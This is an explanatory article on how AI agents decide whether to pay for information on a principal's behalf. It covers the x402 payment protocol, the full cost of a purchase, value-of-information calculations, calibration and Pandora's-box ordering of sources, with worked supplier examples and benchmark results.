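# When an AI agent should spend its principal's money to acquire information

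## What it means for an AI agent to buy information for someone

AI agents are software systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. Many can now buy information as they work, using money that belongs to whoever set the task. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested how well AI models spend a client's money. In one task, an imaginary family office, a firm that manages a single family's wealth, wanted the combined market value of three companies and the profit or loss on three trades. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first had to buy share prices, share counts and trading records from simulated sellers. With a budget of $0.024 for the whole job, it began with twelve purchases at $0.001 each, including a sheet of figures from a company filing.

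The family office is the principal, the person or organisation that pays and whose interests the purchase should serve. The model is the agent, the AI system that chooses and makes purchases on the principal's behalf. The mandate is the principal's instructions on what the agent may buy, for what purpose and up to what amount. Here the mandate was to compute two figures, spend at most $0.024 on data and report the expenses separately. It left the agent to choose the sellers and decide what to check before paying.

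"Principal" and "agent" are old terms in law and economics. The standard American legal text, quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), describes an agent as a person who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. That definition refers to two persons, so it fits software only by analogy. Economists use the terms more loosely, for any case in which one party delegates economic activity to another, and that sense is enough for judging whether a purchase was a good one.

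Most of what agents can buy on their own is small and digital. In Chen and colleagues' test, a web search cost $0.010, the contents of one page $0.002 and a listing from a prediction market $0.0075. The sellers in a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* include Firecrawl, which copies web pages for $0.01 a query, and Browserbase, which rents out browser sessions. A browser session is computing power, but renting one counts as buying information when the agent uses it to collect data. Agents can also buy paywalled articles, laboratory tests and expert answers, which usually cost more and sometimes take days to arrive. *Paying to Know* (Ventirozos and Shardlow, 2026) proposes that agents doing ordinary shopping pay sellers and reviewers small sums for verified facts about a product before buying it.

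### From quote to use

To buy information, an AI agent first identifies something it does not know, finds a seller, gets a price, and decides whether the information is worth that price. If it pays, it receives the data, checks that it matches what the seller offered, and uses it in its answer.

The middle of this cycle, from quote to delivery, often runs over x402, an open payment protocol launched in May 2025. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase developed it and has since handed it to a foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) opened in July with forty members, Visa, Mastercard and Google among them. The name comes from the numeric codes with which web servers answer requests. Code 404 means that a page does not exist; code 402, "Payment Required", lay unused for decades. Under the protocol a seller's server uses it to quote a price. x402's *Client / Server* sets out the exchange in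 six steps:

1. The agent's software requests a resource, such as a filing, from the seller's server.
2. The server answers with code 402, the price and the payment details.
3. The agent's software signs a payment with its digital wallet and repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
4. The server verifies the payment, either itself or through a facilitator, a company that checks and settles payments for sellers.
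5. The server settles the payment, which moves the money on a blockchain.
6. The server returns the filing with a confirmation of payment.

Buyers nearly always pay in USDC, a digital token that tracks the US dollar. According to Coinbase, payments settle in about a second, and the buyer's signature covers the amount, the recipient and an expiry time, so nobody can raise the sum afterwards. The buyer needs no account with the seller.

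Card fees are too high for payments this small. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) lists the standard US online rate for Stripe, a payment processor, as 2.9% plus $0.30. On a filing that sells for $0.001, the fixed fee alone is three hundred times the price. Coinbase charges sellers $0.001 per settled payment after the first thousand each month, which still equals the filing's full price.

The speed has a drawback for buyers, who can't reverse a payment. x402's *FAQ* describes the basic form of payment as a push payment, irreversible once executed, and there is no card company to reverse it. A buyer gets a refund only if the seller makes a new transfer back. The *FAQ* mentions escrow, in which the money is held until some condition is met, only as a possible future addition. In the sequence above, settlement also comes before delivery, so a buyer who receives an empty or mistaken file has already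 paid for it. Coinbase says the arrangement protects sellers from fraudulent reversals and puts the burden on buyers to choose whom they pay. *Refunds*, from the competing Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), also defines no refund procedure and leaves refunds of one-off charges to the seller's goodwill.

A buyer can end up paying twice even when the seller is honest. Coinbase warns that this may happen if an agent creates a new payment while an earlier one is still pending. x402 has two extensions that are off unless developers switch them on. One lets software retry a request without a duplicate payment, and the other lets a wallet reopen content it has already bought.

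The sums are small so far. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) counted about $52.7 million across 198.9 million x402 settlements since May 2025, an average of about 26 cents each. Hodge then removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that looked like spending by AI agents. Ordinary scripts can make the same payments and leave the same record. The range may be too low, because Hodge's test classifies an address as a script if it keeps paying one fixed price, and some agents do that too.

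### The full cost of a purchase

The seller's price is often the smallest part of the full cost of buying information, which also includes the computing, delay and human attention needed to get the information and use it. When Chen and colleagues tested twelve models with live data, computing made up between 58.4% and 99.9% of each model's total spending on the research questions. Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of $0.0068 per question on data and $2.2028 on computing. These computing figures include reasoning that the models would have done without buying anything, whereas the full cost of a purchase includes only the computing that the purchase adds.

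That addition can still be large. Smith (2026), in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, reports on research at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab into agents that write software. Before each new action, such an agent re-reads its instructions and everything it has received since, so the principal pays for a bought document again at every later step. Suppose a filing runs to 50,000 tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill, and the agent takes twenty more steps at $2 per million tokens read. The agent reads a million tokens of filing in those steps, so a filing priced at $0.001 costs the principal about $2, less any discount for repeated text.

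The Stanford research also found that the same agent could cost up to thirty times more in one run of a task than in another, and that models consistently underestimated how much computing they would use. An agent that weighs purchases against its own forecast of computing costs will therefore lean towards buying.

Delay matters when the decision has a deadline, or when the facts change while the agent waits. Attention is the time the principal spends approving a purchase or reading the result. Ventirozos and Shardlow count it as a cost alongside the payment, and say the agent should raise the trade-off with its owner once the cost of further investigation approaches the value at stake. For very cheap items, asking the principal can cost more than the purchase. Ten seconds of a person's time at $36 an hour comes to ten cents, a hundred times the price of the filing sheet.

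### Why information is an unusual good

Information has value only through the decisions it improves, so the same data can be worth a good deal to one buyer and nothing to another. Chen and colleagues recorded a case in which two models, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Luna, each paid $0.0075 for the same hourly price data to answer the same question. GLM's answer earned 87 points out of 100, while Luna's earned none because the prices it reported failed a required check.

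A buyer can also rarely judge information before seeing it, and has less reason to pay after seeing it. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) formalizes this problem by treating an information good as an uncertain quantity, the value that quantity actually has, and a price. Before inspection, the buyer can only average over the values the quantity might take. Inspection reveals the actual value, which changes what the information is worth to the buyer. For example, the worth of a credit check on a supplier is initially an average over good and bad reports. If the report turns out to be good and the principal would have signed the contract anyway, the check has not affected the decision.

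Buying the same information twice is usually wasteful because a second copy of a filing, unlike a second tonne of coal, adds nothing to the first. But some purchases only look like repeats. Today's share price is a different fact from yesterday's, and a second laboratory's measurement can expose an error in the first. An agent should keep a record of its purchases because it may otherwise be unable to tell these cases from true repeats.

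### Overspending and underspending

Information has value only through the decisions it affects. Its value, V, is how much better the principal can expect the decision to turn out with the information than without it, before subtracting the full cost, C. An agent overspends when it buys information with V below C, even if the budget allows it, and underspends when it fails to buy permitted information with V above C.

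Suppose an agent with a $20 budget is choosing a supplier, and assume each price is the full cost of the information. The agent pays $3 for a market report that will improve the choice by $1 on average, so it has overspent by $2 even though it has $17 left. It then declines a $5 credit check that would save the principal $60 on average. This is underspending, and it costs the principal $55 on average, even though the agent's expenses look low.

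Both definitions apply at the time the agent decides whether to buy, so a credit check that comes back clean was still worth buying if a bad result was likely enough and missing it would have been expensive enough. Permission is a separate matter. An agent that buys information outside its mandate has exceeded its authority, even if the information is valuable. Not buying from a forbidden source doesn't count as underspending.

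The family office's task illustrates how little an agent's total spending shows about whether it overspent. After the first twelve purchases, one seller asked for a second payment for a filing sheet that the agent had already bought. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid another $0.001 and finished at $0.013, little more than half the budget, but Chen and colleagues failed the run for a duplicate payment. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, bought the sheet from another seller for $0.010, finished at $0.022 and passed. Whether Sonnet overspent depends on whether it already had the sheet. If it did, the second payment was wasted even though the total was well within the budget, but by the same reasoning so was the money Opus spent on a replacement. If the seller was withholding the sheet, paying again was $0.009 cheaper than buying it elsewhere, and the reason to refuse is to avoid rewarding a seller who charges twice.

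### Why spending authority differs from ordinary tool use

Agents constantly use tools to open files, run calculations and search their own systems. A needless step of this kind wastes some computing, but the agent can usually discard the result and carry on. When an agent buys information, it gives the principal's money to an outside party that wants to be paid again, and correcting the answer later does not recover the money.

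When an AI agent buys information, its principal bears the whole cost. A human buyer who wastes an employer's money risks losing their reputation, bonus or job. An AI agent has no money or career of its own, so price affects its choices only as much as its training or instructions make it.

The agent also selects the evidence behind the answer that the principal reads, and the principal seldom learns what the agent chose not to buy. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent can value a company correctly after paying twice for the same filing, and that it can pay exactly the agreed price and then use figures from the wrong market. The answer and the spending therefore need separate checks.

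Kolt names information asymmetry, discretionary authority and loyalty as the characteristic problems of agency, and a purchase of information involves all three. The agent knows more than the principal about what was on offer. Its mandate leaves it room to choose, and the principal has no assurance that it will choose in the principal's interest. The usual remedies with human agents are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt doubts that these will work as well on systems that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions people cannot interpret. Payment by web request makes monitoring harder still. Hodge observes that no human reviews a payment between the agent signing it and the facilitator sending the money, and that the payments are so small and numerous that controls designed for human buyers miss them.

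## Working out what a piece of information is worth

To avoid overspending or underspending, an agent has to estimate the information's value, V, before buying it. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out decision analysts' standard method for doing this in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard developed it in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Howard's example was a construction company that was bidding for a contract and wanted to know how much it should pay to learn the lowest competing bid.

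The calculation has six steps:

1. List the actions open to the principal, the possible states of the world that matter to them, and the payoff from each action in each state. Give each state a probability.
2. Find the action with the best average payoff on present knowledge. That average is the value of deciding now.
3. For each answer the information might contain, revise the probabilities and find the best action again.
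4. Average the payoffs of those best actions, weighting each by the probability of the answer that leads to it.
5. Subtract the value of deciding now. The result is V.
6. Subtract the full cost, C. If anything is left, the information is worth buying.

Suppose an agent is advising a company on whether to sign a contract with a new supplier. If the company signs, it gains $10,000 if the supplier is good and loses $15,000 if the supplier is bad. If it doesn't sign, its payoff is zero. The agent puts the probability of a good supplier at 0.7, so signing is worth 0.7 × $10,000 − 0.3 × $15,000 = $2,500 on average. This is more than zero, so without more information the company should sign.

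If the agent could find out for certain whether the supplier was good, the company would sign with a good supplier and turn down a bad one. Its average payoff would be 0.7 × $10,000 = $7,000, which is $4,500 more than it gets by signing now. This $4,500 is the expected value of perfect information, and no source of information about the supplier can be worth more. It is also the expected cost of a mistake, since a company that signs now has a 30% chance of losing $15,000. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, a guide to gathering evidence on medical tests, explains the figure as that expected cost and treats it as the most a health system should spend on further research.

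Real sources make mistakes. Suppose a credit agency sells a report that rates the supplier as good or bad. The agency gives a good rating to 90% of good suppliers and, wrongly, to 20% of bad ones. Multiplying these rates by the agent's probabilities gives the chance of each combination:

| | Agency rates it good | Agency rates it bad |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier is good | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Supplier is bad | 0.06 | 0.24 |

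The probability of a good rating is 0.69. If the rating is good, the probability that the supplier is good rises to 0.63 / 0.69, or about 0.91, and signing is worth about $7,826. If the rating is bad, that probability falls to 0.07 / 0.31, or about 0.23. Signing would then lose about $9,355 on average, so the company should decline. With the report, the company's average payoff is 0.69 × $7,826 = $5,400, which is $2,900 more than the $2,500 from signing now.

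This $2,900 is the expected value of sample information, the value of a particular imperfect source. It equals the $3,600 saved by avoiding bad suppliers (0.24 × $15,000) minus the $700 lost by turning away good ones (0.07 × $10,000). If the report's full cost is $500, buying it leaves the company $2,400 better off on average.

In symbols, p(s) is the probability of state s, U(a, s) is the payoff from action a in that state, and r is a possible result, such as a good rating. Σ means the sum over all possibilities, and max means the highest value any action gives.

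Value of deciding now = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) U(a, s)

Value of perfect information = Σₛ p(s) maxₐ U(a, s) − value of deciding now

Value of sample information = Σᵣ p(r) maxₐ Σₛ p(s | r) U(a, s) − value of deciding now

Here p(s | r) is the probability of the state after seeing the result. Bayes' rule gives it as p(r | s) p(s) / p(r), the division that turned 0.7 into 0.91. In the first formula the principal must choose a single action to cover every state, while in the second it can choose a different action for each. The formulas apply to one purchase at a time. When several sources are for sale, the worth of each depends on what the earlier ones revealed, so the order of buying matters.

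### Why an accurate report can be worth nothing

Now suppose the company has dealt with the supplier for years, and the agent puts the probability that the supplier is good at 0.98. Signing now is worth $9,500 and perfect information is worth $300. The credit report is as accurate as before, but it is worth nothing because the company would sign whatever the rating. A bad rating would lower the probability to about 0.86, and signing would still gain about $6,500 on average.

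| Probability that the supplier is good | Best action now | Value of perfect information | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Don't sign | $2,000 | $0 |
| 0.40 | Don't sign | $4,000 | $1,800 |
| 0.60 | Either | $6,000 | $4,200 |
| 0.70 | Sign | $4,500 | $2,900 |
| 0.90 | Sign | $1,500 | $300 |
| 0.98 | Sign | $300 | $0 |

The report is worth most at a probability of 0.60, where signing and not signing are equally good. Its value falls as either action becomes better than the other, and reaches zero at 0.25 and about 0.92. *The Value of Information and Control*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, states the general rule that information has zero value if the best decision is the same whatever the agent observes.

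An agent therefore shouldn't rank purchases by how much they would reduce its uncertainty. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) makes the same point about messages between language models. A query can reveal a lot about the model receiving a message but have no value if it doesn't change the best message to send. Current agents are weak at distinguishing facts that would change a decision from facts that wouldn't. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on planning tasks, and the models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32–41% of those that did not.

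### What wrong probabilities cost

The calculation is only as accurate as the agent's calibration, which is how well its stated probabilities match how often things turn out true. An agent is overconfident if it gives many suppliers a 0.98 chance of being good and only 70% of them are. It calculates that a credit report on each of these suppliers is worth nothing, so it doesn't buy one. Because of this underspending, the company forgoes an average of $2,900 per supplier, or $2,400 after subtracting the report's full cost.

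The opposite error also costs money. Suppose the agent puts the chance that a supplier is good at 0.7 when it is really 0.98. It buys the report and advises the company to turn down any supplier with a bad rating. That saves $240 on average by avoiding bad suppliers (0.016 × $15,000) but loses $980 by turning away good ones (0.098 × $10,000). The company ends up $740 worse off, on top of the $500 it paid for the report. The textbook result that information never has negative value, because an agent can always ignore it, assumes that the agent's probabilities are right. This agent should ignore a bad rating, but it acts on it because it overestimates the chance that the supplier is bad.

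Many smaller errors are harmless, because a wrong probability costs the principal money only when it changes a purchase or a decision. If the agent uses a probability of 0.8 when 0.7 is right, it values the report at $1,600 instead of $2,900, but it still buys the report at $500 and gives the same advice after each rating.

Some current models are overconfident enough for that to happen. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on questions about a collection of financial documents and asked them to state their confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more, averaging about 98%, and got about 82% of those right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when it had only the relevant documents, but was overconfident by about five points in the same confidence range when irrelevant ones were added. The test had only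 41 questions, and its automatic grader rejected some correct answers, so the true gaps may be smaller.

If the same gap held for judgements about suppliers, a stated probability of 0.98 would correspond to an actual probability of 0.82. The credit report is worth $1,340 at 0.82, but the overconfident agent would value it at zero.

### Getting the numbers from a language model

A language model can estimate most of the quantities in the formulas itself. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, used one to decide when an agent should ask its user a question. The cost in their case is the user's effort, but the calculation is the same as for a purchase:

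1. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, or each condition a patient might have.
2. It proposes a few questions, each with a small set of possible answers.
3. It predicts which answer it would get under each possibility, which gives the overall chance of each answer.
4. For each answer, it adds the imagined exchange to the conversation and estimates the probabilities again.
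5. The agent calculates the value of each question, subtracts the cost of asking, and asks the best one. If no question has a positive net value, it stops asking and acts.

Dong and colleagues tested this method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old models, on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. They compared it with asking a fixed number of questions and with asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. They tuned these alternatives separately for each task and cost. Their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions without such tuning.

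One pair of games shows why a confidence threshold is a poor guide to when to stop asking questions. A correct animal guess earned 1 point, a correct diagnosis earned 10, and each question subtracted 0.05. In the animal game, the method stopped after eight questions, when the model was only 55% confident, because another question was no longer worth 0.05 points. In the diagnosis game, it kept asking at 90% confidence because a correct answer was worth more. The model's leading diagnosis at that point was wrong, and it changed to the right one after further questions.

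The method did worse when questions were expensive. With Gemini on the mixed guessing games, it scored 5.01 at a cost of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best rival. At 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates should not average below zero, because it can always decline to ask. The model was therefore probably overvaluing its questions. Dong and colleagues also found that its probabilities were less well calibrated for diagnosis than for animals.

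Purchased data is harder to value than a yes-or-no answer because a market report, for example, might contain almost anything. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* points out that a buyer who doesn't know what kind of fact a seller will reveal also needs probabilities for the possible kinds. In practice, an agent can group the possible contents by the action they would lead to. For the supplier decision, it needs the chance that the report would lead the company not to sign, and the chance that not signing would be a mistake.

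*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) concentrates on getting the probabilities right before the agent acts. In its main test, Qwen3-8B, a small model, could retrieve a document before answering a factual question. Retrieval multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a discount, γ, which varied between 0.1 and 0.65. The best rule is to retrieve when γ × p(correct with the document) is at least p(correct without it). If γ is 0.5 and the model is right 60% of the time with a document, it should retrieve whenever its chance of being right without one is 30% or less.

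Applying the rule requires an estimate of the model's chance of answering correctly unaided, and its stated confidence was a very poor guide to this. The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.618. Ding and colleagues corrected this with isotonic regression, which uses questions with known answers to fit a non-decreasing curve from stated confidence to actual success rate. If the model is right a quarter of the time when its stated confidence is 90%, for example, the correction turns 90% into 25%. The correction reduced the calibration error to 0.029. They then put the corrected probability in the model's instructions and let the model decide whether to retrieve.

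On 1,000 questions, the average reward was 0.293 with the corrected probability and 0.283 without it, compared with 0.213 for always retrieving and 0.226 for never retrieving. In a second task, the model had to read a data file of unknown format and could pay to test its guesses about the format. After training on this task, models that received format probabilities earned 0.268, compared with 0.259 for those that did not.

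The improvement was much larger in a puzzle where the model had to find a prize in one of three boxes and could pay to check a box before choosing. The model followed the best strategy 94% of the time when given the exact probabilities, compared with 23% without them. Even a small model can weigh cost against uncertainty when given the right probabilities, but getting those probabilities is the harder problem.

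Giving a model inaccurate probabilities can be worse than giving it none. Ding and colleagues repeated the file task with deliberately degraded probabilities. The reward fell from 0.269 to 0.251 when they scrambled 40% of the predictions, and to 0.203 when the predictions were 95% confident in a wrong format. Both results are below the 0.259 the model reached with no probabilities.

Recalibration also needs past cases with known outcomes, and it works only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents were overconfident, but that their confidence was still useful for ranking their likely successes. Recalibration can fix that kind of overconfidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a narrow case study, found that for five of the six models it tested, confidence didn't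 help identify which answers were correct. The best correction for such a model is to replace every confidence figure it gives with its average success rate. The probabilities are then correct on average, but they are identical, so the agent can't use them to decide which questions are worth paying to check.

Researchers have tried other remedies. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that instructions alone do not reliably remove overconfidence, but that sampling several answers and combining them with the model's stated confidence can help. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models contained well-calibrated information about accuracy that their stated confidence did not reflect, and brought the two closer by adjusting the models' internal activity. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large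 Reasoning Models* (2026) improved calibration across 16 benchmarks by adding a training stage. A principal who rents a model over the internet can usually sample and recalibrate, but the other two methods need access to the model itself.

### Putting a dollar value on a better decision

A model can estimate probabilities, but the payoffs depend on what the principal wants. Dong and colleagues set the payoffs by hand, at 1 point for an animal and 10 for a diagnosis. An agent working for a company can often find the figures in the company's own documents, such as the profit on a contract, the penalty for late delivery or the cost of replacing a failed supplier. If the benefit is saved time, the agent can multiply the hours saved by a wage. If it finds nothing usable, it can ask the principal what a mistake would cost and reuse the answer for many purchases.

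Health economists face this problem when they value research, because the benefits are partly in health. They use a threshold, which is the most a health system will pay for one more unit of some outcome. *Testing and Treating Women after Unsuccessful Conservative Treatments for Overactive Bladder* used £28,000 per woman successfully treated and, separately, £20,000 per quality-adjusted life year, which is a year of life in full health. Switching from the first measure to the second raised the value of perfect information from £36 million to £98 million in one analysis and lowered it from £77 million to £40 million in another.

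When an agent is unsure of the stakes, it can work out how large they would have to be for the information to be worth buying. Suppose it doesn't know how much a bad supplier would cost the company, but the other figures in the example hold. The $500 report then pays for itself if the loss would be between $5,000 and about $97,000. A smaller loss would be too little to justify the expense, and a larger one would make the contract so risky that it is barely worth signing even after a good rating. The agent can buy the report if it knows the loss falls somewhere in that range, even without a more exact estimate.

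The agent should not be free to make up the stakes of a decision. Doubling both payoffs in the example doubles the report's value to $5,800, so an agent that overestimates the stakes can justify almost any purchase that might change the decision. Figures from the mandate or the principal's documents are safer because someone else can check them.

### When the principal dislikes risk

A small firm that could not absorb a $15,000 loss would prefer $2,500 in cash to a gamble that averages $2,500, but the calculation so far treats the two as equal. A paper by Howard in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) represents this attitude with the formula u(w) = −e^(−w/ρ). Here w is the outcome in dollars, u is how much the principal values it, and ρ is the principal's risk tolerance. A smaller ρ means a stronger dislike of risk.

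The formula converts any gamble into a certainty equivalent, the sure sum that the principal would consider equally good. For a company with a risk tolerance of $20,000, signing now is as bad as a certain loss of about $1,160, so it would not sign without more information. The most it should pay for the report is the difference between its certainty equivalents with and without it, which is about $3,990, compared with $2,900 for a company that is indifferent to risk. Perfect information is worth about $6,440 to the first company and $4,500 to the second.

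A stronger dislike of risk can also make a report worthless. With a risk tolerance of $5,000, the company would refuse to sign even after a good rating, because the remaining 9% chance of a bad supplier is still too high. The report can't change the company's decision, so it is worth nothing, although perfect information is still worth about $4,650.

These adjustments matter only when the stakes are large relative to the principal's risk tolerance. For a company with a tolerance of $1 million, the certainty equivalent of signing now is about $2,434, so plain averages are good enough. They are also good enough for most purchases that agents make today. But an agent advising a household on a mortgage, or a small firm on its largest contract, should ask how much loss the principal could bear.

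### When the inputs are guesses

These calculations can make guesses look more precise than they are. The agent has to estimate the chance that the supplier is bad, the cost if it is, and the accuracy of a report it has never used. It may also have left out the best option. A graduate student in operations research notes in the LessWrong post *Value of Information: Four Examples* that decision analysis tends to assume a complete and unbiased model of the problem, and adds that for a choice such as a career, listing the options is probably harder than picking among them. Howard and Matheson likewise say that most of the effort in a real analysis goes into formulating the right problem and interpreting the results, rather than into computation.

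An agent often needs only a rough answer, and it can get one with little work by calculating the value of perfect information. This doesn't depend on the accuracy of the source, which is often the hardest thing to estimate. Suppose an inspector offers to visit the supplier's factory for $10,000. At a probability of 0.7, perfect information is worth $4,500, so the agent can decline without knowing how good the inspector is. It could decline even without knowing the probability, because with these payoffs perfect information is worth at most $6,000.

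The textbook applies this bound to a building with a fire alarm. The agent currently infers from people leaving that the alarm has gone off, and a relay would let it hear the alarm directly. Knowing for certain whether the alarm had sounded would be worth 16.3 units, but the relay costs 20, so it is not worth installing. *Cost-effectiveness of direct surgery versus preoperative octreotide therapy*, a study of treatments for pituitary tumours, also calculated the value of perfect information first. It planned to value particular kinds of research only if that figure suggested that more studies could be worthwhile.

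The bound can rule out a purchase but can't show that one is worth making. It doesn't rule out the $500 credit report, so the agent then has to consider how accurate the report is. Rough figures may be enough here too. If the agency's error rate for good suppliers stays the same, the report is worth buying as long as the agency gives a bad rating to at least 27% of bad suppliers. If the agency is as accurate as first assumed, the report is worth buying when the probability of a good supplier is between about 0.29 and 0.88. An agent whose guesses fall well inside these ranges can buy with some confidence, and one whose guesses are near the edge loses little by choosing wrongly.

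The same check shows which guesses are worth refining. *Does directly administered antiretroviral therapy represent good value for money in sub-Saharan Africa?* estimated the value of research on each group of inputs to a model of HIV treatment. Better information about the therapy's cost was worth about $1.7 million, and better information about its effectiveness was worth about $850,000. Better information about the other groups, including patients' chances of moving between stages of illness, was worth nothing.

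This reply has two gaps. First, the bound is too low if the agent is overconfident. An agent that states a probability of 0.98 gets a bound of $300, but if the right probability is 0.7, the bound should be $4,500. An agent with a record of overconfidence should therefore calculate the bound from the lowest probability it considers plausible, or use the $6,000 maximum. Second, the bound covers only the options the agent has listed. If a third supplier would be better than either signing or not signing, the calculation leaves out the value of looking for one.

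Working out the value of information costs money too. With five candidate sources and two possible answers from each, the method of Dong and colleagues requires a model to estimate its probabilities ten more times. Those estimates cost very little compared with a $500 report, but they can easily cost more than a company filing priced at $0.001. For items that cheap, the agent does better with a rule set once for a whole class of purchases, such as buying any filing that it doesn't already have and that the final answer will rely on.

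## Choosing which source to buy first and when to stop

Many questions have more than one source that might answer them, and an agent that values each source separately can buy too much or too little. For the company deciding whether to sign with a new supplier, the credit report was worth $2,900 and cost $500. Suppose a second agency sells a report of the same accuracy at the same price, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first agency's. The second report is also worth $2,900 on its own, but the two together are worth only $2,990, because the second rating rarely changes the decision once the company has the first. An agent that adds up the separate values expects $5,800 of information for $1,000, so it pays $500 for a second report that adds only $90.

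The first rating also affects what the second is worth. After a good rating, the second report is worth about $130, because a bad second rating would narrowly persuade the company not to sign. After a bad rating, it is worth nothing, because the supplier would be too risky even if the second agency rated it good. If both agencies work from the same filings, they will tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the second report worth even less.

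One purchase can also make another useful, and much of a paid call's value comes from the later steps it makes possible. Suppose a search of court records would be worth $2,900, but the agent can run it only with the supplier's registration number, which a registry sells for $5. The number can't change the decision by itself, and the search is impossible without it, so an agent that values each item alone buys neither. For this reason, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, criticise budgeting methods that treat the values of tools as independent and additive.

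In principle, an agent could avoid these errors by planning for every possible sequence of answers and working backwards from the end. This is impractical because the amount of calculation grows too fast. An agent can buy ten sources in more than 3.6 million different orders, and each order branches with every answer.

### Pandora's box

One kind of search has a much simpler solution, which the economist Martin Weitzman found in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). In his problem, Pandora has several closed boxes, each with a prize of unknown value. She knows the odds for each box and the cost of opening it. The prizes are independent, so opening one box tells her nothing about the others. She can open as many boxes as she likes, in any order, but keeps only the best prize. An agent is in a similar position when it needs one supplier, or one copy of a document, and has several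 places to look.

Weitzman gave each box a reservation price, z. This is the value of the best prize in hand at which opening the box stops being worth its cost. It is the number that solves

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

where c is the cost of opening the box, X is the unknown prize and E means the average over its possible values. The right-hand side is the average improvement on a prize already worth z. If the box turns out to hold less than z, Pandora keeps what she has and the improvement is zero.

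The best strategy is to open boxes in order from highest z to lowest, and to stop when the best prize found so far is worth more than the z of every unopened box. A box's z depends only on its own odds and cost, so ten boxes need only ten calculations.

Suppose an agent wants to know what a competitor charged for a past contract. Archive A charges $10 for a search and has a 30% chance of finding the contract itself, which would be worth $100 to the principal. Archive B charges $5 and has a 50% chance of finding a press summary worth $60. The summary adds nothing if the agent has the contract. The reservation prices are:

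- Archive A: 0.3 × (100 − z) = 10, so z = 66.7
- Archive B: 0.5 × (60 − z) = 5, so z = 50

The agent should search A first. If it finds the contract, it stops, because the contract is worth $100, which is more than B's reservation price. If it finds nothing, it searches B.

Starting with A is better, even though searching only B gains $25 on average and searching only A gains $20. An agent that starts with B always ends up paying for both, because even if it finds the summary, a 30% chance of improving from $60 to $100 is worth $12, and A costs $10. An agent that starts with A avoids B's $5 fee 30% of the time, which saves $1.50 on average. Its average gain is $37.50, compared with $36 for starting with B.

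In Weitzman's own, more extreme example, a research department can spend 15 on a process that will save either 55 or 100, with equal odds, or 20 on a process that has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. The second process costs more, is riskier and has a lower average payoff, but the department should try it first. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) gives its reservation price as 140, compared with 70 for the first process, when waiting costs nothing. A box's low outcomes don't reduce its reservation price, because the searcher can always keep something better.

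When a source either has what the agent wants or doesn't, the formula simplifies to z = R − c/p, where R is the value of finding it, c is the source's price, and p is the chance that the source has it. If several sellers might have the same document, R is the same for all of them, so the agent should start with the one that offers the highest chance of success per dollar. A $0.01 search with a 40% chance therefore comes before a $0.05 search with a 90% chance. Weitzman's full formula also discounts results that arrive later, so a slow source has a lower z than an otherwise identical fast one.

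The rule assumes that Pandora can open every box if she wants to, so it doesn't apply if the mandate allows only one archive search. In that case the agent should choose B, which gains $25 instead of $20. The rule also doesn't cover the two credit reports, because the company combines their ratings instead of keeping the better one. For evidence of that kind, the agent has to calculate the value of the next report from what it already knows, and consider items together when one is useless without the other.

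### Where the assumptions fail

Real sources are seldom independent. If one news archive has nothing on a company, the others probably have little either. Weitzman thought that, other things being equal, it is better to open first a box whose prize is closely correlated with the others, because it also tells Pandora about them. But he doubted that this could be made into a simple rule except in elementary cases. Later work supports his doubt. According to Beyhaghi and Cai's survey, if prizes can be correlated in any way, no efficient method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of what the best order chosen in advance would earn.

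An agent can still get an approximate answer by recalculating every z after each purchase. Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* to decide which of several AI models should answer a question. Their system started with a rough estimate of each model's performance, which they treated as free, and could pay for a better estimate. They scored the system by adding the quality lost by choosing the wrong model to the cost of the paid estimates, averaged over a range of prices, so a lower score is better.

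| Method | Mathematics, 2 models | Factual questions, 3 models | Mixed questions, over 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay for an estimate | 0.117 | 0.150 | 0.393 |
| Always pay | 0.128 | 0.141 | 2.356 |
| Pay when the free estimates are close | 0.105 | 0.128 | 0.389 |
| Use reservation prices | 0.105 | 0.118 | 0.386 |

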